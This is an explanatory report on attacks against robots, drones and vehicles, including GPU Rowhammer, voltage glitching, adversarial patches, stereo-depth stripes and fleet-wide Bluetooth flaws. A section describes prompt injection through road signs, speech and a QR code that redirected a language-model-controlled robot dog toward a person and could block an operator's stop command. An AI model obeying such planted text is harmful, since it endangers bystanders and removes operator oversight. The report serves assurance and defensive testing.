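*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, August 2026) presented a much more intensive form of Rowhammer and compared it with the GPUHammer method. On the most vulnerable card, the RTX A5000, the tested memory contained about 16.8 million blocks. GPUHammer flipped 658 bits, for which the formula predicts 0.013 double flips. The new method flipped 94,389 bits, for which the formula predicts about 266 double flips, and the test found 306. The number of flips rose about 143-fold, which increased the predicted number of double flips roughly 20,000-fold. Nvidia's advice was reasonable for the attacks of 2025, but the improved attack eliminated its safety margin.

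| Attack | Error correction | Cards on which bits flipped | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer, 2025 | Off | A6000 | Model accuracy fell to about 0.1% |
| GPUBreach, April 2026 | Off | A6000 | Control of the host computer |
| GPUThor, August 2026 | Off | A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | Privilege escalation in about a minute |
| GPUThor, August 2026 | On | A6000 | Control of the host computer after about four days of preparation |

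The GPUThor paper gives evidence that the attack took over a computer with an A6000 card while error correction was on. The other three cards were in a cloud service that did not let the researchers switch error correction on. Double bit flips on those cards make a similar result likely, but nobody has demonstrated it. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* goes beyond this evidence by reporting that the attack took over computers with all four cards while error correction was on.

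With error correction on, the researchers caused 94 errors on the A6000 that the system detected but couldn't repair, about one an hour, and one silent error. A detected error shuts down every program on the GPU until someone resets it, but programs can still use the corrupted data for about 10 milliseconds before the shutdown. The researchers used this gap to take over the host, but only with the IOMMU off. With both error correction and the IOMMU on, the takeover relied on the one silent error. This shows that the attack is possible, but one case on one card isn't enough to estimate how often an attacker would succeed.

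Error correction is still worth having in a robot. It repairs most accidental bit flips and turns many deliberate ones into a visible crash, which is safer than a wrong answer if the robot can stop safely without its GPU. A safety argument should claim only these benefits. Since August 2026, Nvidia has advised using error correction and the IOMMU together, watching for unusual numbers of memory errors, and restricting untrusted programs. The team planned to publish its attack code on 15 November 2026, so an evaluator should assume that attackers have it.

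### Are cars and robots vulnerable to Rowhammer?

All of these GPU attacks require the attacker to already be running a program on the machine, and someone who can do that on a robot may have simpler ways to cause harm. Rowhammer is most useful to an attacker whose program has few privileges, such as an outside supplier's navigation add-on that has no access to the brakes. The safety case may include the claim that a fault in the add-on cannot affect the brakes because the operating system keeps the two apart. Rowhammer can break that separation even if the operating system has no bugs.

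Some attacks do not require the attacker to run a program on the machine. *Thunderhammer* (2025) describes one that works through a computer's sockets for expansion cards and Thunderbolt devices, as well as earlier attacks through network cards, which worked only with particular software or settings. The threat model for a robot with an exposed maintenance port should therefore include malicious devices as well as malicious programs.

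The four GPUThor cards are workstation parts. Cars and small robots more often have compact computers whose main processor and GPU share low-power memory. Researchers have flipped bits in several generations of this memory on ARM processors, the kind found in phones and many robots. The GPUBreach paper cites an attack that used a phone's built-in GPU to flip bits in the memory it shared with the processor. Of the published attacks, this one used the hardware most like a robot's computer. But nobody appears to have published a successful Rowhammer attack on the computer of a production car or robot.

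Results for one memory chip don't transfer reliably to another. GPUHammer caused no bit flips on a laptop RTX 3080 or on the A100, a server GPU, and GPUThor caused none on the newer cards its developers tried. Negative results can also become outdated. According to *TFL* (2026), the first successful attack on DDR5, a recent type of memory, worked on only one of ten modules, but a later attack caused flips reliably. A robot maker can reasonably treat Rowhammer as a plausible threat to its hardware and test the exact board it uses. The test report should state which attack methods were tried, and the maker should repeat the test when better methods appear.

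The assurance argument should also cover the company's cloud computers. If the company trains or stores its models on a rented GPU that other customers share, a corrupted weight could reach every robot in the next update. A fingerprint taken after the corruption would only show that each robot had received the same damaged model.

### Voltage faults in a drone's flight controller

An attacker with physical access to the hardware has other ways to cause faults. A processor needs a steady supply voltage to finish each operation on time, so after a brief drop it may skip an instruction or store a wrong value. Disturbing the clock signal has much the same effect. A strong electromagnetic pulse or a laser can cause faults in a smaller area of the chip.

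Liu and colleagues collected rough equipment costs and a reported success rate for each method:

| Method | Equipment cost | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage or clock disturbance | $50 to $600 | 1.4% |
| Electromagnetic pulse | $4,000 to over $10,000 | About 2% |
| Laser | $500 to over $50,000 | About 100% |

The success rates come from different experiments on different chips, so they are only loosely comparable. At 1.4% per attempt, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding within 50 independent attempts and a 95% chance within 213. Someone who has bought a robot can restart it thousands of times at home to try to defeat the start-up check that blocks unauthorised software. Liu and colleagues list real voltage or clock attacks on a smart meter and a Starlink satellite terminal, and an electromagnetic attack on control units from cars.

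An attack on a drone in flight is harder because the fault has to occur at the right moment. Hsiao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Glitch in the Sky*, studied this problem in PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot. PX4 has failsafes that respond to emergencies, for example by flying home if the radio link fails. The researchers ran the failsafe code on a development board with a processor from the same family as those in many PX4 flight controllers, and briefly lowered its voltage.

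They tested three emergencies: a lost radio link, a critically low battery and an even lower "emergency" battery level. In all three, faults could make the code choose no action. Other faults reset the processor or produced an invalid command. They also simulated faults in software, and in the emergency battery case, 1,363 of 26,976 faults, or about 5%, had an effect that an attacker could exploit.

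Hsiao and colleagues tested the effects on flight only in a flight simulator, where they manually set the failsafe's decision to "no action". After a lost radio link or a critically low battery, the simulated drone stayed where it was instead of flying home. At the emergency battery level it still landed, apparently because another part of PX4 took priority. The researchers call suppressing the emergency landing the most devastating exploit in that scenario, but their simulation suggests that the complete autopilot would still land the drone.

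An attacker might therefore stop a drone from returning, but the results do not show that an attacker could crash it on command. The drone would hover until its battery was nearly empty and then land wherever it was, which could allow a thief to collect it or bring it down on a road. Testers should inject faults into the complete system as well as into single functions, because a test of the function alone would have overstated the danger in one of the three cases.

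Safety engineers already plan for random processor faults, often by having a second processor repeat the calculation, but a drop in a shared power supply can disturb both processors. Rating schemes usually rate an attack as less likely if it requires physical access. That assumption is more reasonable for an aircraft in a locked hangar than for a robot parked on a pavement.

### Making a correct answer arrive too late

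Some tasks in a robot have deadlines. If a task has to check for obstacles every 50 milliseconds, a correct answer after 100 milliseconds may be useless. Engineers therefore calculate each task's worst-case execution time, the longest it could take on that computer, and plan the schedule so that every task meets its deadline even when it takes that long.

Abgrall, Méndez Real and colleagues (2026), in *JENGA*, found that a defence against Rowhammer can invalidate it. The defence, an option in recent DDR5 memory, counts how often programs open each row. When a row's count reaches a threshold, the memory pauses normal work and refreshes the neighbouring rows, which adds to their counts.

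In the attack, a low-priority task uses its own memory to bring many rows just below the threshold that triggers a refresh, then pushes one row over it. The refresh pushes a neighbouring row over the threshold, which triggers another refresh, and so on. The memory has to accept some normal requests between the pauses for these refreshes, so the chain of refreshes continues while the next task runs, perhaps the one that controls the brakes. The attacker never touches that task's data, and no bits flip.

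In a simulation with standard test programs, the attack caused delays of up to 200% of a task's worst-case execution time. When the researchers set every counter to the worst possible value, the running time of one program rose by 249%. But programs that rarely used the memory hardly slowed down, and in some long-running programs the extra pauses made up only a small share of the total running time. If an obstacle check that normally takes 50 milliseconds slowed down by 249%, it would finish about 125 milliseconds late. In that time, a delivery robot moving at 1.5 metres per second would travel another 19 centimetres, and a car at 50 kilometres per hour another 1.7 metres.

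Abgrall and colleagues derive a corrected limit that includes the defence:

worst-case execution time = C + M + R

Here *C* is the longest running time without any refreshes, *M* is the time lost to the Rowhammer defence, and *R* is the time lost to ordinary refreshes. With the memory settings in the simulation, the limit on *M* simplifies to:

M ≤ (min(r, a) + Σ ⌊aⱼ / T⌋) × t

- *r* is the number of rows that the attacker can prepare.
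- *a* is the number of times that the task opens any row, and *aⱼ* is the number of times that it opens row *j*.
- *T* is the threshold, which was 128 in the main experiments.
- *t* is the longest single pause, 365 billionths of a second.

The first part of the bracket is the number of pauses the attacker has prepared. It can't exceed *a*, because each pause needs a new request from the task. The second part is the number of pauses the task would cause by itself. The symbol ⌊ ⌋ means that the result is rounded down.

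For example, a task might need 2 milliseconds without refreshes and open rows 20,000 times in total, but each row fewer than 128 times. If the attacker can prepare 5,000 rows, *M* is at most 5,000 × 365 billionths of a second, or 1.8 milliseconds. If the attacker can prepare all 65,536 rows in one section of the memory, the task can trigger at most 20,000 pauses, because it opens rows only 20,000 times, and *M* is at most 7.3 milliseconds. Adding about 6% for ordinary refreshes gives a worst-case execution time of about 4.0 milliseconds in the first case and 9.8 milliseconds in the second, compared with 2.1 milliseconds if engineers ignore the defence.

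The corrected limit was higher than every running time the researchers observed under attack, though for some programs it was much too high. A developer can lower it by restricting the number of rows that untrusted tasks can use. Giving each task its own area of memory doesn't remove the problem, because a pause stops the whole memory.

Nobody has shown this attack on a physical computer. The simulated computer had one processor core, no operating system and no cache (fast memory that would absorb many requests). The attacker knew the value of every counter, which real software cannot read directly, and could compensate for ordinary refreshes, which also change the counts. Abgrall and colleagues think that an attacker could work out the counts from small differences in memory speed. Even without a demonstration on real hardware, the result undermines timing evidence that engineers collected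 with an older type of memory, or without an attacker's task running first. Turning off the defence would avoid the delays but leave the memory more exposed to bit flips, so the developer has to include both risks in the assurance argument.

### Malicious and counterfeit chips

The attacks described so far exploit genuine hardware. An attacker in the supply chain could instead add a component or alter a chip before the hardware reaches the robot's maker. Malicious hardware could have any of the four effects and could stay inactive until a particular date or signal, like a backdoor in a model.

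Counterfeiters usually aim instead to make money by selling used, rejected or relabelled parts as new. A counterfeit chip may fail early or lack one of the genuine part's protections, such as error correction, without anyone having planned an attack. An evaluator should distinguish counterfeits from planned attacks, because a test for poor quality may expose a counterfeit but is unlikely to activate a hidden function.

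There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a malicious chip changing the behaviour of a car, drone or robot. Hsiao and colleagues assume that an attacker intercepts a flight controller during delivery, hides a small circuit board inside its case and reseals it. The board would draw power from the controller and lower the controller's voltage at a chosen moment. They did not build this board, and their experiments used laboratory equipment connected to an exposed circuit. Liu and colleagues list a modification for the Nintendo Switch games console among real voltage or clock attacks. The modification makes a small implant more plausible, but it does not show that one could detect an emergency in flight and act at the right time.

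Few buyers open sealed electronics or know what every component should look like, so here too a lack of reported attacks is weak evidence of safety. Spot checks are as weak as they are for poisoned images. If one of 1,000 flight controllers contains an implant, a company that opens 50 at random has only a 5% chance of finding it. X-raying every unit and comparing the images with a trusted example could reveal an added board, but would probably miss a small change inside a chip. To guard against such a change, the company depends largely on records of who made the chip and who handled it before it arrived.

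## What can an attacker do through sensors and instructions?

A delivery robot with a clean model and genuine, working hardware still depends on what its cameras and microphones pick up. An attacker who can't reach the training data or the chips can change the scene in front of the robot, interfere with a sensor from outside, or give the robot a false instruction. The satellite-navigation spoofing in Ukraine interfered with a sensor, and the traffic cones in Denver changed the scene.

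Dstl distinguishes three sets of inputs that a model may receive. The operational set contains inputs from normal use, the failure set contains inputs received when another part of the system has broken, and the adversarial set contains inputs received during an attack. The same blurred image of a pedestrian can belong to all three, because it could result from rain, a cracked lens, or grease that somebody smeared on the lens. Developers can collect examples of the first two sets by driving in the rain and using cracked lenses. They can't sample the adversarial set in the same way, because an attacker chooses its contents after studying the finished system.

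### How a false input travels through a driverless car

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, reviewed 121 papers and traced how a false reading can move from a sensor to the wheels. One of their examples is a ghost car. Lidar measures distance by sending out laser pulses and timing their reflections. An attacker who sends well-timed pulses of their own can make the sensor register points where there is only empty road. The ghost then has to pass through five stages:

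- Sensing. The false pulses must match the real ones closely. Newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses or mark them, which lets the sensor reject many forgeries.
- Perception. A trained model groups the points into objects. This stage can amplify the attack, because a few well-chosen points may be enough for the model to report a whole car. It can also absorb the attack if the system compares the lidar with a camera that shows an empty road.
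- Tracking. The tracker links detections in successive frames into one moving object. It usually ignores something that appears only once. After it has accepted the ghost, however, it can keep the ghost alive through frames in which the attack fails.
- Prediction and planning. The car forecasts where each object will go and plans around it. A ghost 30 metres ahead in the next lane is harmless there. If it seems to drift sideways, the forecast may put it directly in front of the car two seconds later, and the planner brakes.
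- Control. The brakes carry out the plan. Whether anyone gets hurt now depends on the traffic behind.

The simplest version of the attack places the ghost, a fake object, directly in front of the car, but faking an object within about five metres of a modern lidar is hard. Zhang, Luo and colleagues consider a drifting ghost more feasible, because it can start farther away and the car will predict that it is coming closer. The attacker has to keep up the deception over many frames, and the car has to give the lidar data more weight than the camera data. In a related physical test they describe, researchers placed objects around a parked car. The resulting lidar errors made the prediction software forecast that the parked car would move, which caused unnecessary hard braking.

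Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* that amplification also occurs because a robot's components rarely pass on how uncertain their outputs are. A planner may therefore act on a doubtful detection as if it were certain.

Some attacks skip most of the stages. Sound at the right pitch can shake the mechanical parts of a drone's motion sensors, making them report movement that isn't happening. The flight controller uses these readings hundreds of times a second to keep the drone level, and no perception model checks them first. The attacker usually has to be close and aim well, and background noise or the sensor's mounting can disrupt the attack.

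Zhang, Luo and colleagues drew their routes by hand from published work, so the routes show what could happen but not how likely it is. The routes also depend on the system having separate stages, but some newer vehicles use one large model that turns images directly into driving commands. In *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri consider the risk higher in such designs. These designs have no separate tracker that would stop a brief error, so an evaluator has to test the whole model.

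### Small changes that alter a model's output

The perception stage has a weakness that researchers first described in 2013. Changes to an image that are too small for people to notice can make a trained model give a wrong answer. The standard definition of such an adversarial input looks for the smallest change that works:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)

Here *x* is the original input, *f(x)* is the model's output, *δ* is the change, and ‖δ‖ measures its size, for example as the largest change to any one pixel.

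Tiny changes to an image can have a large effect on a model's output. Suppose a simplified model multiplies each of 150,000 pixel values by a weight of plus or minus 0.01 and adds up the results. If an attacker changes every pixel by 0.4% of the brightness range, always in the direction that raises the total, the total rises by 150,000 × 0.01 × 0.004 = 6. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the total by only about 0.015. A model can therefore seem very stable when a developer tests it with random noise, even though an attacker could easily mislead it.

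Outside the laboratory, an attacker can rarely change every pixel in a camera's image. A sticker covers only part of the scene, though it can be plainly visible as long as nobody removes it. It also has to keep working as the camera moves. An object of length *s* at distance *d* covers about *f·s/d* pixels, where *f* is now the camera's focal length in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 10-centimetre sticker is 10 pixels wide at 10 metres but only 2.5 pixels wide at 40 metres, which loses most of its detail. An oblique view squashes the pattern, and sunlight or a street lamp changes its colours.

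Researchers who design physical attacks therefore look for a pattern that works on average over many simulated views:

maximise the average of S(f(t(x + δ))) over all t in T

*T* is a collection of changes in distance, angle and light, *t* is one of them, and *S* scores how close the output comes to what the attacker wants. The attack may still fail if the real street differs from the simulated ones. According to Zhang, Luo and colleagues, precision often drops because of weather, lighting and sensor noise, and because attackers rarely know their target's exact sensors and software. A test report should state the distances, angles and lighting conditions under which an attack worked, since success at one distance gives little information about others.

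### Stripes, tape and false distances

Many robots judge distance with two cameras side by side. A point on a nearby object appears at noticeably different positions in the two images, while a distant point hardly shifts. The distance *Z* follows from the shift *d*, the focal length *f* and the gap *B* between the cameras:

Z = f × B / d

To find the shift, the software searches the right-hand image for the patch that best matches a patch in the left-hand one. Regular stripes cause trouble because several patches match equally well. *DepthVanish* (2025) expresses this with a matching cost *C*, which is low when two patches look alike. If the pattern repeats every *s* pixels, then for any whole number *n*:

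C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + n·s)

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras 12 centimetres apart, an object 6 metres away shifts by 20 pixels between the two images. If the object has stripes that repeat every 5 pixels, shifts of 15 and 25 pixels match just as well, so the software may report a distance of 8 metres or 4.8 metres.

*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida, 2026) reports that researchers tested several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models and found this weakness in all of them. In a driving scenario, they projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The perception system of the vehicle behind underestimated the distance to part of it by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The announcement gives neither the errors in metres nor a success rate, so it shows that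 the mechanism works across different designs, but an evaluator can't use it to estimate how often an emergency stop would result.

The size and arrangement of the pattern also matter. *DepthVanish* reports that when a pattern was simply repeated within a small patch, the software estimated 7.1 metres for an object 7 metres away, which is nearly correct. The paper concludes that a small patch needs a more structured design. The Florida team found that a small pattern in the right place can be enough. If a developer tries one striped poster and sees no error, that is therefore weak evidence that other patterns would also fail.

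Sara Rampazzi, who led the Florida research, stresses that the same error can occur without an attacker, for instance at a fence with regular slats. Stripes therefore belong in both the operational set and the adversarial set. The team changed the depth calculation to recognise repeated patterns, and this kind of repair helps in both cases.

Attackers can also alter the sensor's view directly. Laskov (2026), in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches*, summarises a "perspective-shift" attack that researchers from Munich presented at VehicleSec in August 2026. The attacker, who must be able to touch the vehicle, sticks a particular kind of tape over a lidar or camera. The name suggests that the tape makes objects appear in the wrong place. Laskov gives no figures for the displacement or the success rate, but if the tape bent incoming light by two degrees, a pedestrian 20 metres away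 would appear about 70 centimetres to one side. That could be more dangerous than a covered lens, because the image would still look normal.

### Do the attacks work on complete products?

A model-level test measures whether an attack changes a perception model's output, while a system-level test measures whether the whole machine then does something wrong. Few researchers have done thorough system-level tests. Zhang, Luo and colleagues examined 59 attacks on object detection or localisation and found that only 4 had been tested on systems that combine several sensors.

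In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published stickers designed to hide traffic signs on four commercial car models from leading US brands. They used stop signs and 25 miles per hour signs and had no access to the cars' software. The stickers failed in 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack. Their overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Poor workmanship is unlikely to explain the low success rate, because the team's copies of the attacks had worked about as well as the originals or better on research models.

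One likely reason is that the cars remember signs. After such a car has recognised a sign once, it keeps the sign in memory until it has driven past. To hide a sign, the stickers therefore have to work every time the car could recognise it. A fake sign has to work only once. If an attack succeeds with probability *p* at each of *n* independent moments, then:

chance of hiding a real sign = pⁿ

chance of showing a fake sign = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

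With ten moments, a hiding attack that works 80% of the time at each moment succeeds overall in about 11% of cases, while a fake sign that works 20% of the time at each moment succeeds in about 89%. Successive camera images resemble each other, so the moments aren't independent and the true gap is smaller, but in the same direction. The memory makes hiding attacks less likely to succeed and fake signs more likely to. Wang and colleagues tried only hiding attacks on the cars, so their low success rate doesn't show that the cars resist fake signs.

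The result also weakens Comiter's scenario of a terrorist who paralyses a city with tape on stop signs, because the same stickers would fail on most of the cars. They could still harm one car model, since the attack was completely reliable in the combinations that did work, including one for which the original paper had reported a success rate below 20%. An attack counted as successful if the car's display failed to show the sign. A driverless taxi might also have the stop sign on its map.

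Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025), in *FlyTrap*, studied drones that follow a person. Such a drone draws a box around its target in the camera image. If the box shrinks, the drone assumes that the person is moving away and flies closer. The attacker opens an umbrella with a printed pattern that makes the tracking model draw its box around a small part of the umbrella. The drone approaches until this smaller box is as large as the original one:

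final distance = (umbrella size / person size) × r × starting distance

Here *r* is the length of the false box divided by the apparent length of the umbrella. For a 1.2-metre umbrella, a 1.8-metre person and an *r* of 0.3, a drone that starts 12 metres away ends up 2.4 metres away, well within reach of a net.

The researchers first used a drone they had built, with tracking models they knew completely. For safety, a person carried it towards the umbrella until the two boxes matched. They then flew three commercial drones, ten times each, without knowing how their software worked. Only one of the umbrellas, with a pattern that resembled a standing person, deceived all three. The table gives the results for this pattern.

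| Drone | Came within 9 m (net gun) | Came within 6 m (attack on its cameras) | Came within 0.5 m (crash) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research drone, carried by hand | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DJI Neo | Started closer | Started closer | 6 of 10 |
| HoverAir X1 | Started closer | Started closer | 8 of 10 |

A second design, which kept shrinking the box as the drone approached, brought the research drone within half a metre in all seven trials for each of two tracking models. This is the basis for the paper's 100% success rate, but with seven trials per model, the true rate could be as low as 65%. The research drone started 6 to 12 metres away, so in some trials it was within net range before the attack began. The DJI Mini 4 Pro did not crash in ten flights, but its true crash rate could still be as high as 26%.

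The pattern that never brought the research drone within crashing distance brought the two lightest commercial drones that close in most flights. Those two drones normally follow from only about 2 metres away, and the researchers suspect that they lack some of the checks in the larger DJI drone. The pattern had also looked unpromising in video tests against unfamiliar models, where its average score was 18.2%, although that measure is stricter than bringing a drone closer.

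The share of attacks that still worked on a complete product ranged from about 7% for the signs to 80% for one drone, and a few attacks worked better on the product than earlier tests had suggested. An evaluator therefore can't estimate a field success rate by applying a fixed reduction to the laboratory rate. A success rate on a research model, whether high or low, doesn't establish whether a particular car or robot is vulnerable. The evaluator needs to test the product itself and repeat the tests after software updates, because a change to the tracker or the sign memory can alter the result even if the perception model stays the same.

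### Robots that take instructions from their surroundings

Stripes and umbrellas make a machine misperceive something, but a robot controlled by a language model can also go wrong when it reads a sign correctly. The model receives its developer's safety rules, its operator's task and whatever it reads or hears in one context. Ma and colleagues explain that nothing strictly separates the rules from the outside material, so the model may treat words on a poster as an order.

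UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) describes an attack that puts misleading text on signs, posters or other objects. It calls this the first academic study of such attacks on robots and vehicles. The method searches systematically for effective wording, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *Prompt Injection Via Road Signs*. Text is generally easier to make work than a physical pattern, because large printed letters remain legible from different distances and angles.

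In August 2026, a team called BT6 demonstrated such attacks on a Unitree Go2 robot dog at the Black Hat security conference in the United States. *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the team paired the robot with two versions of Gemini Robotics-ER, an AI model for robots, and used only the robot's built-in camera and microphone. The team did not break into the controller, steal a password or change the robot's software.

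In one test, people spoke near the robot, and the model took their words as part of its context and could choose more aggressive behaviour. The team compared the robot's actions before, during and after the speech. In another test, the team showed the camera a QR code containing an instruction to find a person in black shoes, run up and jump. The robot's behaviour changed noticeably. Antipov's headline describes an attack on a person, but he reports no injury and gives no success rate. The demonstration shows that an outsider's words can change how the robot moves, but not how reliably this happens or whether it would happen with other models.

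BT6 described three kinds of failure. An outside instruction may make the robot move against its task or safety rules. The attacker's material may replace the operator as the source of commands. The robot may also ignore, delay or reinterpret later commands because of earlier input. The third kind matters most for a safety case that relies on a remote operator to stop the robot. If the stop command must pass through the same language model, the attack that starts the dangerous behaviour could also prevent the operator from ending it.

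The harm depends on which actions the model can call. In the Go2's software, BT6 found a function named for attacking people and a command that turns off obstacle avoidance. A developer can remove such functions, which is easier than making a model immune to persuasion, but a robot that can only walk and turn can still walk into someone. The damage can also extend to the robot's computer. A talk published by the German hacker association CCC describes how one sentence to a Unitree humanoid's language model led to full control of the machine.

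### Why attacks are hard to separate from legitimate use

A delivery robot sometimes has to obey strangers. A builder may shout at it to stop because there is an open trench ahead, or put up a handwritten sign that sends everyone to the other side of the street. A prankster can use the same words. The company can require its own operators to prove their identity electronically, but not every passer-by. The robot may roll into the trench if it ignores all strangers, but if it obeys them all, anyone who speaks to it can control it.

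One compromise is to let signs and voices make the robot more cautious but never less. A stranger could then make it slow down or stop, but couldn't send it towards a person or switch off its obstacle detection. This rule would have blocked the QR code's instruction to run and jump. Anyone could still halt a robot by shouting, much as the man in Denver halted taxis with cones.

Physical attacks can look ordinary too. Xie and colleagues surveyed 200 people in the United States, and only 5.9% found the FlyTrap pattern suspicious. The person under the umbrella may also have a good reason for using it, such as escaping a stalker's drone. But a depth camera should report the same distance whether the stripes in front of it belong to a fence or an attacker, so the delivery company can test its robots with stripes, tape and dirty lenses and require correct or safely cautious behaviour in every case.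 The right response to a spoken or written instruction, however, depends on who is giving it and why. The company has to set a limit on what a stranger may make the robot do, and then pay skilled testers to try to persuade the robot to exceed it.

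## How do attacks spread between connected systems?

A delivery robot has to rely on some of the machines and people it works with. It installs software from the company's update server, uses a shared map and follows commands from a remote operator. An attacker who controls one of these can make the robot do harm even if its own model, chip and sensors work correctly. Computer Weekly's *Why embodied AI security extends beyond the robot* (2026) predicts that attackers will target the credentials, cloud services and update channels that control robots and vehicles.

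### What one robot trusts

In the hypothetical delivery fleet, each robot depends on five other parties:

| Trusted party | What the robot accepts | What an attacker in its place could do |
|---|---|---|
| Update server | Any software or model signed with the company's update key | Replace the software on every robot |
| Cloud service | Commands from anyone with a valid credential, such as a password or digital certificate | Command robots that belong to someone else |
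| Operator's control station | Steering and stop commands | Steer a robot, or hold back a stop command |
| Shared map | Reports of closed paths and obstacles | Block a route or send robots onto a road |
| Robots and vehicles nearby | Their positions and what they see | Invent an obstacle or hide a real one |

The control station and the cloud service also trust the robots. The station reads messages from every robot, and the service adds the robots' reports to the map, so an attacker who captures one robot has a way into both.

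Passwords and signatures establish who sent a message, but not whether the sender is honest or still controls its own computer. So for each party in the table, an assurance argument needs a claim about what the robot will do if that party sends it something harmful.

An assurance argument needs separate evidence for the link between the robot and its operator. INCIBE's advisory on the Vision 60 robot dog covers two flaws in its controller app, as well as the robot's missing login. Modern Robotics & A.I. explains that a modified app could join a live session without the real operator noticing, and that an attacker on the local network could cut the operator off and prevent them from regaining control. A safety case that relies on the operator to stop the robot would fail during such an attack.

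### From one machine to the next

Many drones and their control stations exchange messages in MAVLink, a format used by both the PX4 and ArduPilot autopilots. Laskov (2026), in *Hacking a drone to attack the hive or control station*, summarises a talk by the security researcher Nick Aleks, who proposes infecting one drone and using it to attack the others or the control station. The infected drone is already connected to them and has some of their trust. Laskov gives no success rate, so an evaluator can use the talk to identify this attack route but not to estimate how likely it is to succeed.

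The best-documented cases of possible spread between robots involve Unitree. In September 2025 the researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth connection that owners use to set up Wi-Fi on the company's robots. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), the keys that protected this connection were built into the firmware (the robots' basic software), and Makris had published them in July. The flaw affected two robot dog models and two humanoid models because they share the same firmware, as NVD's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025) records.

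Makris and Finisterre warned that an infected robot could scan for others in Bluetooth range and infect them without human help. Their published demonstration only restarts a robot, so the spread was a prediction. They first contacted Unitree in May and went public after it stopped replying. On 29 September the company said it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon.

A year later, Olivier Laflamme took over the G1 humanoid through the same kind of Bluetooth connection. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) lists firmware up to version 1.5.2 as vulnerable, which is newer than any G1 version in the agency's record of the 2025 flaw. Stealing one robot's key no longer gave access to all of them, but *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) explains that Unitree's cloud service would unlock a robot's key for any logged-in customer. The robot's security therefore depended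 on a check that the remote server did not perform.

Unitree could add the missing check in its cloud for all robots at once, but the flaws in the robots required new firmware, which took longer. On 28 August, The Hacker News could not confirm that any release fixed them (*Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, 2026). Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that version 1.5.5.0, released on 1 September, blocks the attack, although Laflamme has not checked this. Until a G1 has the fix, an attacker who gets in could replace its AI models or switch off its collision detection, which is dangerous in a robot that weighs about 40 kilograms.

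How far such an infection spreads depends on how many robots meet. A simple estimate uses the average number *R* of robots that each infected robot infects before somebody repairs it:

R = n × p

Here *n* is the number of vulnerable robots that come within range, and *p* is the chance of infecting each one. If *R* is below 1, the infection dies out after reaching an average of 1/(1 − *R*) robots, including the first. Suppose *p* is 0.25. A delivery robot that passes two others on the street has an *R* of 0.5, and an outbreak reaches two robots on average. In a depot with 40 others in range overnight, *R* is 10, and the infection will probably reach most of them. Laflamme's test with two robots gives a little evidence about *p* and none about *n*. The company can reduce *n* by switching Bluetooth off in the depot, a precaution that Víctor Mayoral-Vilches of Alias Robotics recommended to Unitree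 owners in 2025.

### False observations from other vehicles

Connected cars can share what their sensors detect, so that one car can react to a pedestrian hidden behind a lorry. They may exchange raw lidar points, lists of detected objects, or feature maps, which are the intermediate numbers a perception model calculates when it turns lidar points into a list of objects. Each car merges the information it receives with its own.

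Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, studied an attacker who controls one of the cars sharing perception data. Encryption and signatures don't protect against this attacker, who changes the data before the car signs it. The team could make another car detect a vehicle that did not exist, or miss a real one, at a place the attacker chose. The attacks succeeded in more than 86% of simulated cases. The team reported that they could also trigger hard braking and collisions in tests with three real vehicles.

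To detect the attacks, each car shared a map that marked the ground as free, occupied or unknown. If one car reports a vehicle where another sees free ground, one of them must be wrong. This check detected 91.5% of the attacks and raised false alarms in about 3% of cases without an attack, but it works only where at least one uncompromised car can see the place in question.

Two of the same researchers later found a way around that check. In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026), the attacker shifts a real vehicle's apparent position by up to half a metre in each frame instead of inventing a vehicle. The earlier check raises an alarm when the cars disagree about more than roughly 2.7 square metres of ground. An invented car 4 metres long and 1.8 metres wide covers 7.2 square metres, but moving a real one of the same size sideways by half a metre changes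 only 4 × 0.5 = 2 square metres.

The small error then grows inside the victim's software. In a typical case, the tracker's estimate of the neighbouring vehicle's position was off by 1.4 metres after several shifted frames, and the forecast of its path over the next two seconds was off by 3 to 5 metres. The software predicts that the neighbouring vehicle will cut in, so the victim brakes.

The team tested this in a driving simulator, where the victim could react:

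- Shifting a vehicle towards the victim's lane caused needless braking in 9 of 12 runs. On average, the victim lost 52% of its speed within a second.
- Shifting a stopped vehicle out of the victim's lane delayed braking in 4 of 10 runs. In the worst case, the victim was 0.1 seconds from a collision and could not stop in time.

With so few runs, the true rates could be anywhere from about 43% to 95% for needless braking and 12% to 74% for delayed braking. The results from recorded traffic are less alarming. The attack made the victim forecast that the other vehicle would come within three metres in 19% to 50% of cases in simulated recordings, but in only 7% to 11% of cases in recordings from real roads.

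The check from 2023 detected 5% to 13% of these attacks. The researchers had set it to raise a false alarm in 5% of honest cases, so at the lower end it did no better than chance. They propose comparing the cars' data separately for each object that could affect the driving. This detected 58% to 84% of attacks in simulated recordings and about half in real ones, at the same false alarm rate. If a car ran this check ten times a second, it would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average, so it would need to wait for several alarms in a row before it stopped trusting a neighbouring car.

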